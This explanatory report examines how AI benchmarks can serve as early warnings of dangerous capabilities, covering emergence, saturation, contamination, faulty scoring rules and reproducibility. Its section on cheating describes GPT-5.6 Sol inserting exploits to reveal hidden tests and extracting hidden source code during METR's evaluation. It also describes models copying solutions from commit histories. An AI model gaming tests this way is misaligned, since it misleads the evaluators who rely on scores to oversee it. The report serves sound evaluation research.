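# Reproducible AI Benchmarks as Early Warnings of Emergent Capabilities

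## What an early-warning benchmark has to do

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring an AI model's performance on them. Researchers and developers use benchmarks mainly to compare models. Since about 2023, some have also tried to use them for early warning. They run the same tasks on successive models and look for signs that a model has gained, or is about to gain, an ability that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping a novice make a pathogen.

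Most of these models are large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict the next word and can then answer questions, write code or operate other software. Testers run a model through a harness, software that gives it tasks, prompts, tools and limits and records what it does. A scoring rule turns that record into a score, in the simplest case the percentage of tasks the model got right. The score therefore reflects both the model and the harness. It also depends on elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, computing power or extra training. Testing agents, which are models that plan and act over many steps with tools, involves more choices. These include the design of the software around the agent and the set-up of the sealed-off test environment, according to NAAIMES (2026), a guide to good evaluation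 practice on the website of Singapore's AI safety institute.

The usual measure of a model's scale is its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used to train it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from over 100 experts, estimates that training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, and that the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOPs.

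### Smooth loss and sudden abilities

A language model's loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the word that actually comes next. Loss falls predictably as training compute increases, roughly following a power law, L ∝ C^(−α), where C is the compute and α is a small positive constant, so the points lie close to a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this steady trend with performance on individual tasks, which can change abruptly. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time, while the 13-billion version managed 8% and the 175-billion version 80%. Both patterns can hold at once because any one task is a tiny part of everything a model can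 produce, so performance on it can change quickly while the overall loss falls smoothly. Ganguli and colleagues compare this with the weather, where a single day is harder to forecast than the average of a season.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) defined emergent abilities as those that small models lack and large ones have, a definition that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still uses. On their graphs, the score stays near the level of guessing up to some amount of training compute and then climbs well above it. They conclude that nobody could have predicted the ability by simply extrapolating from the smaller models. This rules out one method of forecasting, extending a line through the smaller models' scores, but leaves open whether some other measurement would have given early warning.

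A model's size has meanwhile become a poorer guide to its strength. Wei and colleagues already warned that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed, since better training data can lower it. Bengio and colleagues add that gains now come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, including letting a model use more computing power on each answer. It is therefore more useful today to define an emergent capability as one that weaker models lack, stronger models have, and extrapolation from the weaker models' scores would not have predicted. Some of the recorded jumps may come from the scoring rule rather than the model, and *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) raises the question of whether those should still be called emergent.

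Chance-level benchmark scores can mislead because they don't show how close an ability is. Word in Context, for example, tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3, trained with about 3 × 10²³ FLOPs, scored no better than chance when given one worked example. Its developers suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be to blame and proposed building a different kind of model. Wei and colleagues report that Google's PaLM later scored above chance without such a change in architecture, at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, roughly eight times the compute.

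Researchers don't yet know how often this will happen again. Bengio and colleagues accept that specific capabilities can appear unpredictably while overall performance improves steadily. But they report that researchers disagree on how unpredictable the jumps are, and that nobody yet knows whether new prediction methods will make them easier to forecast. Both sides accept that the jumps came as a surprise, but differ over whether better tools would have predicted them.

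### Detecting, predicting and warning of harm

The plan to build such instruments for dangerous abilities goes back to *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), written by researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes. The paper proposed that before a large training run, a developer should study weaker models that "might provide early warning signs" and try to forecast how the planned model will score. During the run, the developer should test for dangerous abilities at regular intervals and delay or pause training if the results are sufficiently worrying. Testing and monitoring should continue after release because users find new uses and new prompts. The phrase "early warning system", which has stuck, appeared in the title of the paper's announcement, *An early warning system for novel AI risks* (Shevlane,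 2023).

Using benchmarks as early warnings involves three jobs that people often treat as one: detecting a jump in capability that has already happened, predicting one that hasn't, and warning of harm outside the test. A benchmark can be good at one of these and useless for the others.

Detection means establishing that a model can do something its predecessors could not. It requires the same tasks for old and new models, comparable harnesses, and scores in the range where the test can tell models apart. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, have already passed through that range. Wei and colleagues report that models trained with about 10²² FLOPs or less did no better than guessing; Ganguli and colleagues, that the largest version of DeepMind's Gopher reached 60%; and Bengio and colleagues, that leading models now score over 90%. A benchmark is saturated when the best models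 score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them, and a jump in capability at that point does not show up in the scores. *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies by Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks that found high or very high saturation in 29.

Prediction is harder because something measurable has to change in today's models before the ability itself appears. Shevlane and colleagues therefore asked for tests with a wide range of difficulty, so that researchers can track a model's progress towards a danger level instead of learning only that the model has passed it. Google DeepMind (2024) described another approach, which combines predictions from expert forecasters with technical methods for judging how close a model is to succeeding at a task it still fails. It presented these as parts of a possible future early warning system,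 which suggests that the work was still at an early stage a year after the first proposal.

Warning of harm requires evidence about people and events, which no list of questions supplies. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) was an early attempt to collect such evidence. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group used only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The biologists with GPT-4 used a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Everyone wrote answers to five tasks, one for each stage from choosing a biological agent to releasing it. Graders scored the answers out of ten without knowing which had been written with GPT-4. Accuracy with GPT-4 was on average 0.88 points higher for the biologists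 and 0.25 points higher for the students. The study measured uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it.

Neither difference was statistically significant, and OpenAI described the result as "at most a mild uplift". It also acknowledged that 100 participants were enough to detect only very large effects, so the study could not exclude a moderate one. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought that even this summary might overstate the results. OpenAI had called the test a potential "tripwire", but it did not know how large an uplift should trigger it. Capability thresholds are meant to set that level in advance.

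### Lead time, false alarms and misses

An early-warning benchmark needs a specified event to warn about. For a test of hacking skill, the event might be the first model that can break into a defended network unaided, or the first real break-in by such a model, and these could be months apart. Once the event is fixed, lead time is the time from the warning to the event, a false alarm is a warning that no event follows, and a miss is an event that happens without a warning.

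The addition scores give a rough idea of how much notice a benchmark could provide. The 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOPs to train and the 175-billion version about 3.1 × 10²³, some 13 times as much. If training compute grows five-fold a year, a gap of that size takes around 1.6 years to cross. OpenAI presented the two models together, but suppose they had come out one after the other at that pace. An observer who treated a score of 8% as the alarm for reliable addition would have had about a year and a half of notice. An observer who waited for 50% would have had none, because the first model to pass that mark was also the first that could add reliably. A lower alarm level gives more notice but also more false alarms, since scores for many abilities may stay at 8% for years.

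Policymakers face the same trade-off, according to Bengio and colleagues. Acting too early can entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. A warning is useful only if it comes early enough to complete the response, whether that means changing the training method, training a smaller model, or adding safeguards to the finished model.

A benchmark can miss a capability because of weak elicitation as well as poor tasks. Shevlane and colleagues note that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that chain-of-thought prompting, which leads a model to write out intermediate steps, could raise its performance significantly. A tester who used plain prompts during those months would have underestimated what the model could do.

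False alarms are hard to count for a different reason. If a developer heeds a warning and adds safeguards, the harm may never occur, and the warning then looks like a mistaken one. The count is more reliable when the predicted event is that a model passes a later, harder test, because safeguards on a released product do not stop researchers from running that test. The count is least reliable when the predicted event is real-world harm, which is also where it matters most.

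### Three grades of reproducibility

Nobody should act on a benchmark's warning if only its developers can reproduce the result. Reproducibility is the degree to which other people can get the same score, or the same conclusion, from the same test. Different levels of reproducibility require different materials.

At the lowest grade of reproducibility, someone applies the scoring rule again to the stored answers and gets the published score. This catches mistakes in marking and arithmetic, and it doesn't require access to the model.

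Reproducing the score on a new run also requires the same model, harness and settings. Models usually pick their words partly at random, so two runs will seldom agree on every item, and their scores need only agree within the range expected by chance. Once a developer withdraws or alters the model, nobody else can rerun the benchmark on the original.

The most demanding grade of reproducibility is reaching the same conclusion with another team's set-up. The second team uses its own harness and prompts, and perhaps its own tasks. Its numbers may well differ, but it must still find, for instance, that the new model can do something the old one could not. An early warning depends most on this grade, because people who misuse a model will not be using the developer's harness.

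How thoroughly outsiders can check a benchmark result depends on transparency, meaning how much of the tasks, settings, records and analysis they can inspect. OpenAI published data from its biology study but withheld the tasks and the marking scheme for fear of spreading dangerous knowledge. Outsiders can therefore check its statistics but cannot re-mark the answers or give the same tasks to a newer model. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that invited comments on a draft guide until 31 March 2026, describes consistent practices for validity, transparency and reproducibility as "only beginning to emerge".

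### A test can repeat perfectly and still be wrong

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model can work out why a laboratory procedure failed, and tests it with 100 multiple-choice questions from a textbook. The model's training data included the textbook and its answer key. The model gets 96 right, and the score stays the same when a colleague re-marks the answers, when the developer repeats the test, and when a rival laboratory runs the questions through its own harness. Then someone rewords the questions and reorders the options without changing the biology, and the score drops to 55. The benchmark gave reproducible results, but it was measuring the model's memory of the textbook.

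The numbers are invented, but the fault is common. Testers use the term contamination when a model's training data contains test items or answers. Bengio and colleagues write that most developers neither track nor disclose it. In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) cites several studies in which paraphrasing test items or changing the names in arithmetic problems shifted scores drastically.

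The textbook test lacked construct validity, meaning that it did not measure the ability its makers said it measured. The term comes from psychology, where researchers use questionnaires to infer traits they cannot observe directly. Kearns argues that AI models call for the same caution, since users care about whether a system can do mathematics rather than its score on a particular mathematics benchmark. A test can lack construct validity even without contamination. In OpenAI's biology study, people with GPT-4 also scored higher for completeness, by 0.82 points among the biologists and 0.41 among the students. OpenAI suspected that this might reflect how much they had written down, because language models produce long answers and people with a search engine do not always note every detail they find.

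External validity, or whether a test result holds outside the test, is a separate matter. OpenAI's participants worked alone, in supervised five-hour sessions, and built nothing. A plan that earns full marks on paper may fail in the lab, and a group with months to work may get further than any participant did. Bengio and colleagues consider the relation between benchmark and real-world performance poorly understood in general. They conclude that real-world effects would remain highly uncertain even if researchers could easily predict benchmark scores.

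## Writing tasks and scoring rules, and keeping the test unseen

Many of a benchmark's faults arise before anyone runs a model on it. Its builders name a capability, collect tasks of varying difficulty that require it, and write a scoring rule. They should then ask people to attempt the tasks and check every item for errors. In 2026, auditors found mistakes from these steps in some of the best-known benchmarks and counted how often they occurred.

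### Naming the capability and sampling tasks

A name such as "chemistry" or "coding" is too vague for a warning because it doesn't specify who would do what with the model's help. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, gives the example of a model that can explain uranium enrichment but cannot supply centrifuges or fissile material. The danger depends on whether the user is a novice, a trained expert, a well-equipped organisation or a state programme that may already have the equipment. A more usable name would be "helps someone with a bachelor's degree in chemistry to plan and troubleshoot a synthesis". The builders would then also know whom to recruit for tests with people.

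Academic benchmarks seldom reach this standard. In *Measuring what matters*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences for construct validity and concluded that very few rigorously evaluate what models can do. Ulurmak and Kurban cite the review as finding that only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. The review did not cover developers' and governments' private tests, which may be better or worse.

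Once the capability has been named, the benchmark needs tasks that require it. *SciHazard* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of scientific hazards in 12 disciplines, criticises earlier tests for asking models to recall facts when the worry is what someone could do with the answers. This criticism helps promote the new benchmark, but it matters for early warning because a model may learn the facts long before it can guide anyone through a procedure. A warning based on recall is therefore likely to come too soon.

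Builders can collect tasks from existing work or pay experts to write them. SWE-bench, a software engineering test released in 2023, draws on existing work. Each problem pairs a resolved issue (a bug report or a request) from one of 12 open-source Python projects with the code change that resolved it. This provides realistic tasks cheaply. But people wrote those issues for colleagues, often with a long discussion to follow, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* attributes many of the benchmark's later faults to that origin. The issue, the final code and its accompanying tests do not always correspond to the same task.

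### Spreading the difficulty

The useful tasks are those that some models pass and others fail, and models can quickly go from failing most of them to passing most of them. OpenAI reports that the pass rate of frontier models on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, devised an index of how far a benchmark has stopped separating the best models. They take the best score s₁ and the fifth-best s₅ on a test of n items, and divide the gap by a rough standard error, which is the size of gap that chance could easily produce:

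R = (s₁ − s₅) / √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

The saturation index is exp(−R²). It approaches 1 as the top models' scores get closer together, and a value of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation. On a 400-question test where the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 88%, the standard error is about 9.5 percentage points, R is 0.42 and the index is 0.84. If the fifth-best model had scored 70%, the index would be 0.03.

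The count of 29 saturated benchmarks out of 60 that Ulurmak and Kurban cite is based on this index, and 14 of the 29 reached 0.9 or more. The saturated share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those over five, but the difference was not statistically significant. Tests designed by experts resisted saturation better than crowdsourced ones of similar age. Akhtar and colleagues also found less saturation in benchmarks with more items, but their formula partly guarantees this. The same scores of 92% and 88% give an index of only 0.41 with 10,000 questions instead of 400.

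A high index can also mean that the leading models are all stuck at a low score, such as 30%, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. Builders need to replace a test when the leading models have bunched near its maximum score, but for early warning they should keep a stagnant one, because the next capable model may score well above the others.

A test that needs replacing may still contain useful questions. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used item response theory, a method from educational testing that jointly estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability. Many of the biology tasks they studied no longer distinguished between models. A harder group still did, and recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that theory links to real-world risk. Averaging over all the tasks would have made those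 gains look smaller by including questions that every recent model gets right.

### Writing the scoring rule

SWE-bench scores a model by running software tests that the model is never shown. The model receives the text of an issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and it has to produce a code change. The change passes only if the tests that used to fail now succeed and the tests that used to succeed still do.

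The first version of SWE-bench rejected many correct solutions, although this way of scoring looks objective. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, three engineers to each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of 138 of those 500, which the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 82 problems (59.4% of the 138).

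In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow. One problem requires making a diagram tool read Python's type hints, and its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide. One of these problems came from a code change that fixed three bugs in a mathematics library. Its description covered only the last bug, but its tests checked all three. The remaining 5.1% had various other faults.

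The 59.4% error rate applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI picked because a strong model had trouble with them. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the full set of 500. If nobody can solve those fairly, a model can score at most 83.6% without cheating. The best score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, so under that limit there were less than three points of headroom and the test could hardly have registered another jump. An observer who assumed a maximum of 100% would have seen 19 points of headroom and slowing improvement, and might have concluded that the models were levelling off.

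Some answers are hard to check with software tests. *SciPredict*, Scale AI's benchmark for forecasting the outcomes of real experiments, uses three formats. Multiple-choice answers are marked right or wrong, and numerical predictions count as correct if they fall inside an interval that experts set beforehand. For free-form answers, a second AI model grades the text against criteria that experts wrote. Automated judges scale well, but *SciHazard* warns that in specialised science they lack the knowledge to tell a workable answer from one that merely sounds dangerous. A scoring rule that rewards how an answer sounds will produce false alarms as models become more fluent, so builders need to check a sample of the judge's marks against those of experts.

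Scoring rules also need to cover refusals. A model that declines a question about toxic chemistry may be able to answer it, so a score that counts refusals as wrong answers measures willingness as well as ability. For capability testing, developers can supply a version of the model that does not refuse, as OpenAI did for its early biology study.

### When the model cheats

Builders must also decide how to score a model that gets the right result by a forbidden route. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, faced this problem in June 2026 while estimating the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task disallows, instead of solving the task as intended. In one case the model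 put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a hidden test suite. In another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had evaluated with the same harness.

The estimate then depended on what METR did with those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
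|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest, for the same model and the same runs. At 2,000 working hours a year, the upper end of the middle interval is between five and six years of work. The spread is wide because few tasks are long enough to make the estimate precise. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite are meant to take 16 hours or more, so rescoring a few long tasks can move the result by hundreds of hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had earlier reached at least 16 hours, which puts GPT-5.6 Sol behind it under the standard rule and far ahead if cheating counts as success.

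Each rule has a defect. Counting cheating as failure correctly records that the model did not do the task. But the estimate may be too low, because the model might have done the task honestly if the shortcut had been closed. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several informative long tasks.

If a developer had promised stronger safeguards at a time horizon of 40 hours, the standard rule would not have triggered them, but either of the other two would have. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art and fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. Because the benchmark result could not settle this, METR relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, the developer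 under evaluation.

A builder can reduce the damage from cheating by writing the rule on it before the first run, reporting the score under each way of treating cheated attempts, and closing the loopholes and rerunning the affected tasks. Task instructions also need to state plainly what is forbidden, since METR believes that their exact wording can influence how often a model cheats. Cheating attempts are worth keeping because extracting hidden source code, for example, takes some of the skill that a hacking benchmark is meant to measure.

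### Human attempts and item audits

Benchmark scores are hard to interpret until people have tried the same tasks. In October 2026, Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark of 600 "dual-use" chemistry questions, whose answers could serve either legitimate research or a weapon. Models averaged about 50%, and the best reached about 67%. Sehwag (2026) reports in *Introducing DualChem* that people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% without AI help and about 48% with it. The average model therefore outscored the unaided graduates. A score for experienced research chemists would be even more useful, because it would show how close the best model's 67% is to expert performance.

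Human attempts also expose bad items, since a task is suspect if competent people with the same information keep failing it. Reading an item is a weaker check than attempting it. Three engineers approved each problem in SWE-bench Verified, but a later team rejected 82 of the problems. That team had the advantage of 64 attempts by a strong model at each problem, which helped show where correct work was failing. This kind of evidence tends to arrive late, because a broken task looks like any other hard task while models are weak. As models improve, they solve the sound tasks, and the broken ones make up a growing share of those left. The errors end up concentrated at the top of the scale, where an early warning would have to come from.

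After giving up SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, and then audited that too. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents with access to the code examined the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement on each, finding 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed every flagged task, and their review put the number at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

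The engineers judged weak tests, which let incomplete work pass, to be the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. About 24.7% had a different main fault, chiefly tests that were too strict or instructions that were incomplete or misleading. Such faults should make a model fail, yet the best models failed only 19.7% of the tasks. A model therefore passed at least 5% of the tasks despite faults that should have made it fail. Some of these passes might be lucky guesses, and others might come from access to the answers.

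Mathematics problems written by specialists have also contained serious errors. FrontierMath, maintained by the research institute Epoch AI, is a set of several hundred unpublished problems, many of which would take a researcher hours or days. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes an update, by 12 June, that addressed errors in 42% of the problems and left 338. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a marketing agency's article and so a weak source, reports that scores rose for all models after the correction while their ranking stayed much the same. The correction would therefore matter little to someone choosing between models, but it might have set off a warning tied to a fixed score.

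### Contamination

The edits to FrontierMath dealt with faulty items, but a sound item can also fail as a test if it was in the model's training data. SWE-bench Verified was especially exposed to this contamination because its problems, their solutions and discussion of them are on the public web. OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company's reviewers considered almost impossible. One required a parameter named `edit_only` that the problem description did not clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the parameter was added around version 4.1 of the software.

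OpenAI then built an automated probe. For each problem, GPT-5 received the description, the reference solution and the tests, and had 15 turns to get details from a target model. Another model judged how much the target had revealed, and a second check made sure GPT-5 had not given the answer away itself. GPT-5.2 reproduced one reference solution exactly from a snippet of the description. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a problem and its solution from the task's ID alone.

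The probe showed that every model OpenAI tested had seen at least some of the problems, but it didn't measure how many points each model gained from memorization. Readers need that figure to interpret a rising score. The two faults also make each other worse. When a test requires a function name that the description omits, a model that has memorized the original code has a large advantage over one that only reasons well. A jump in the score may then mean that a newer training set contained more of the answers.

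Models can get access to answers during a test as well as before it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking site Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models were copying solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes. Deleting those histories from the test environment prevents this. Contamination in training is harder to undo because there is no easy way to remove what a model has already learned.

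One defence is a canary string, a unique marker that builders put in every test file so that developers can find the file and filter it out of their training data. It works only if developers do the filtering and people who copy the questions elsewhere copy the marker too. Another defence is to use recent material. Scale AI drew every SciPredict question from papers that first appeared online after 31 March 2025. This protects the test against models trained on earlier data, but the protection fades as newer models arrive. A third defence is to use problems with no known solution, which training data therefore can't contain. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 open problems from the collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. But such problems are all very hard, so they are of little use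 for measuring weaker models, and few dangerous capabilities can be scored with an automatic proof-checker.

### Open or private test sets

The remaining defence is to keep the questions secret, but then outsiders can no longer check them. In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, an independent auditor who had worked through all of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks judged 15% to 24% of them unsolvable. FrontierMath's problems were unpublished, so outsiders could not check them in the same way, and the errors remained until the benchmark's owner looked for them.

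FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* quotes Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, saying that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests and that DualChem's data are held out so that users can trust the results. Scale sells evaluations and so benefits when governments want their own, but OpenAI's findings on SWE-bench Verified support his argument. Keeping a test secret does not keep it useful indefinitely, however. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between 52 public and 8 private benchmarks. Eight is a small sample, but the result is plausible because a model that has truly improved will also reach top scores on a hidden test.

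Hazardous subjects give a further reason for secrecy, because a good question about making a toxic compound may reveal which step is difficult, and its marking scheme may explain how to get past it. DualChem covers molecular design, synthesis and purification. Chemistry experts, most with advanced degrees, wrote the questions, and doctoral-level reviewers checked each one before including it. Specialists at the US government's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of NIST, helped set the scope and question categories. This process is more careful than collecting issues from GitHub, but careful authorship is weak evidence that a hidden set is sound, since experts also wrote and vetted FrontierMath's problems, and 42% of them needed correction.

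Publishing a sample of the items is the simplest compromise. Suppose the builders of a 600-question test released 60 questions chosen at random, and outsiders found 18 of them broken. The error rate in the whole test would then probably be between about 18% and 42%. That range is wide, but even its low end is high enough that nobody should rely on the scores. The builders could also compare results on the released and hidden questions. If the two sets were equally hard to begin with, and a later model scores 80% on the released questions but 60% on the hidden ones, contamination is the likely explanation. The method works less well for hazardous subjects, because the builders would have to leave out the most dangerous questions. The sample would no longer be random, and outsiders would not have checked the items that matter most for a warning.

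A semi-private test set is unpublished, but its owner runs it on models hosted by their developers, so every run sends the questions to the company whose model is being tested. If that company stores the questions and trains on them, its later models will have seen the test, and outsiders usually cannot verify whether this has happened. Owners can limit the exposure by running the set rarely and by reserving a second group of questions for when a result would trigger an alarm.

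Independent custodians can ease the problem of trust. An institute with no model to sell could hold the items, let vetted specialists inspect them, run the tests and publish an error rate with the scores. It would still need access to the models, on terms that developers decide. OpenAI supports FrontierMath, a benchmark on which its own models compete. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published report. METR says it changed no conclusions because of this review, which it understood to be a check for confidential material. It also acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information, and advises readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

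## Running the model and recording the run so that others can repeat it

Even when the tasks are sound and secret, two competent teams can test the same model on them and get scores tens of points apart because they chose different software, budgets or settings. If they don't report those choices, nobody can tell whether a higher score came from a better model or a better set-up. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, reviewed 164 scholarly works and 100 records from practitioners and found that many apparent model failures originate elsewhere in the system.

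### Settings that change the score

Models with the same product name can differ. According to a footnote in OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the GPT-5.6 Sol in ordinary ChatGPT chats differs slightly from the one available to programmers. Companies that host a model may also store its parameters at lower precision to save memory, or limit how much text it can read at once. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, therefore tells testers to record both the exact version and the provider. It also advises them to try a few questions first and compare the results with published scores, because a faulty set-up can lower a model's performance in ways that are hard to see in an average score.

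Prompts and tools determine what a model can attempt. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which tool-use mistakes accounted for more than half of an agent's failed tasks, and others in which supplying a missing tool improved performance by over 10%. Instructions can also conflict, because the benchmark, the harness and the model's provider may each add their own.

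Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each word. Even at a temperature of zero, two runs can differ, partly because of how providers batch requests. Reasoning effort controls how much a model works through before it answers. Higher settings generally raise scores and costs, though by different amounts in different subjects.

Budgets matter most for agents. Kirgis and colleagues cite research on hacking agents whose performance rose log-linearly with the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) they could use, so that each tenfold increase added about the same number of points. A test that stops at one million tokens therefore can't show what an attacker could achieve with ten million. Time limits and hardware have similar effects. If an agent has an hour to finish, a slow processor can make it fail the task, and a program that runs out of memory may crash even if the model's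 plan was good. Testers should report the token budget, time limit and hardware and, where possible, the score at several budgets.

The number of attempts also changes what a score means. If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and its chance of succeeding every time is p^k. With p = 0.8 and five attempts, these chances are 99.97% and 33%. The higher figure matters for misuse, because an attacker who can check the result and try again needs only one success. The lower figure matters to a company that wants an agent to handle refunds, since the agent has to get every one right.

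The average success rate for one attempt is not enough to reliably calculate the rate for several. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If every attempt at every task had a 55.9% chance of success, the model would have solved about 96% within four. Its failures must have been concentrated in certain tasks, which is a reason to publish results for each task.

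Safeguards can completely hide an ability. OpenAI switched off Astra's production safeguards for ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks, and the model scored 100%. The public version refuses to write such exploits. A score is hard to interpret unless the report specifies which version the testers ran, because a test without safeguards shows what someone might do after getting around them, while a test with safeguards shows what an ordinary user can get.

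Scoring code needs a version number as well. Kirgis and colleagues note that a scoring bug in HCAST, a set of tasks used by METR, led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, overly strict margins for a correct answer led to a 17% underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5. Anyone who repeats those tests with corrected code will get a higher score from the same model. Recording the commit hash, which identifies an exact version of the code, lets readers trace the difference to the code.

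### METR repeats its own measurement

METR made several of these changes at once in Time Horizon 1.1, its January 2026 revision of its estimates of how long a task models can complete. It moved its tests from Vivaria, a framework it built in 2023, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. It also enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks by adding 73 and removing 15, and revised another 53.

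Comparing the old and new estimates could not separate the effect of the framework from that of the tasks, so METR ran five models on the old tasks in both frameworks. The table gives each model's 50% time horizons in minutes.

| Model | Vivaria | Inspect | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | +5% |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | +34% |
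| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | −7% |

When METR compared scores task by task, only GPT-4o and o3 differed significantly between the two frameworks, and both did better in Vivaria than in Inspect. METR takes this as reasonable evidence that the two models were somewhat sensitive to the prompts and surrounding software, and that Vivaria's version led them to perform slightly better. The larger change for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was not statistically significant. On the new tasks, the three models METR ran in both frameworks got nearly the same estimates in each, with o3 at 116 minutes in Vivaria and 119 in Inspect.

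METR concluded that most of the revision came from the new tasks and from chance, and only a small share from the framework. The official estimate for o3 rose from 94 to 121 minutes, even though the move to Inspect had lowered it on the old tasks. Without the side-by-side runs, someone comparing the two official figures might have attributed the increase to the new framework rather than the new tasks.

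METR re-estimated 14 of its 33 models. Some of the rest were no longer publicly available. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the software that connects a model to its tools, and others were too far behind the best models at their release to affect the trend. METR had tested an early GPT-4 and o1-preview on the new tasks in Vivaria before those two models were retired. Its full trend line since 2019 therefore combines old estimates for the earliest models with new estimates for later ones.

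This seriously limits early warning, because evaluators can only see a jump by comparing a model with earlier ones. An evaluator who plans to change frameworks should run both frameworks while the older models are still available. Developers could help by keeping models open to evaluators after withdrawing them from customers. METR has published its data for both versions, so outsiders can at least redo the analysis.

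### A standard harness or the strongest one

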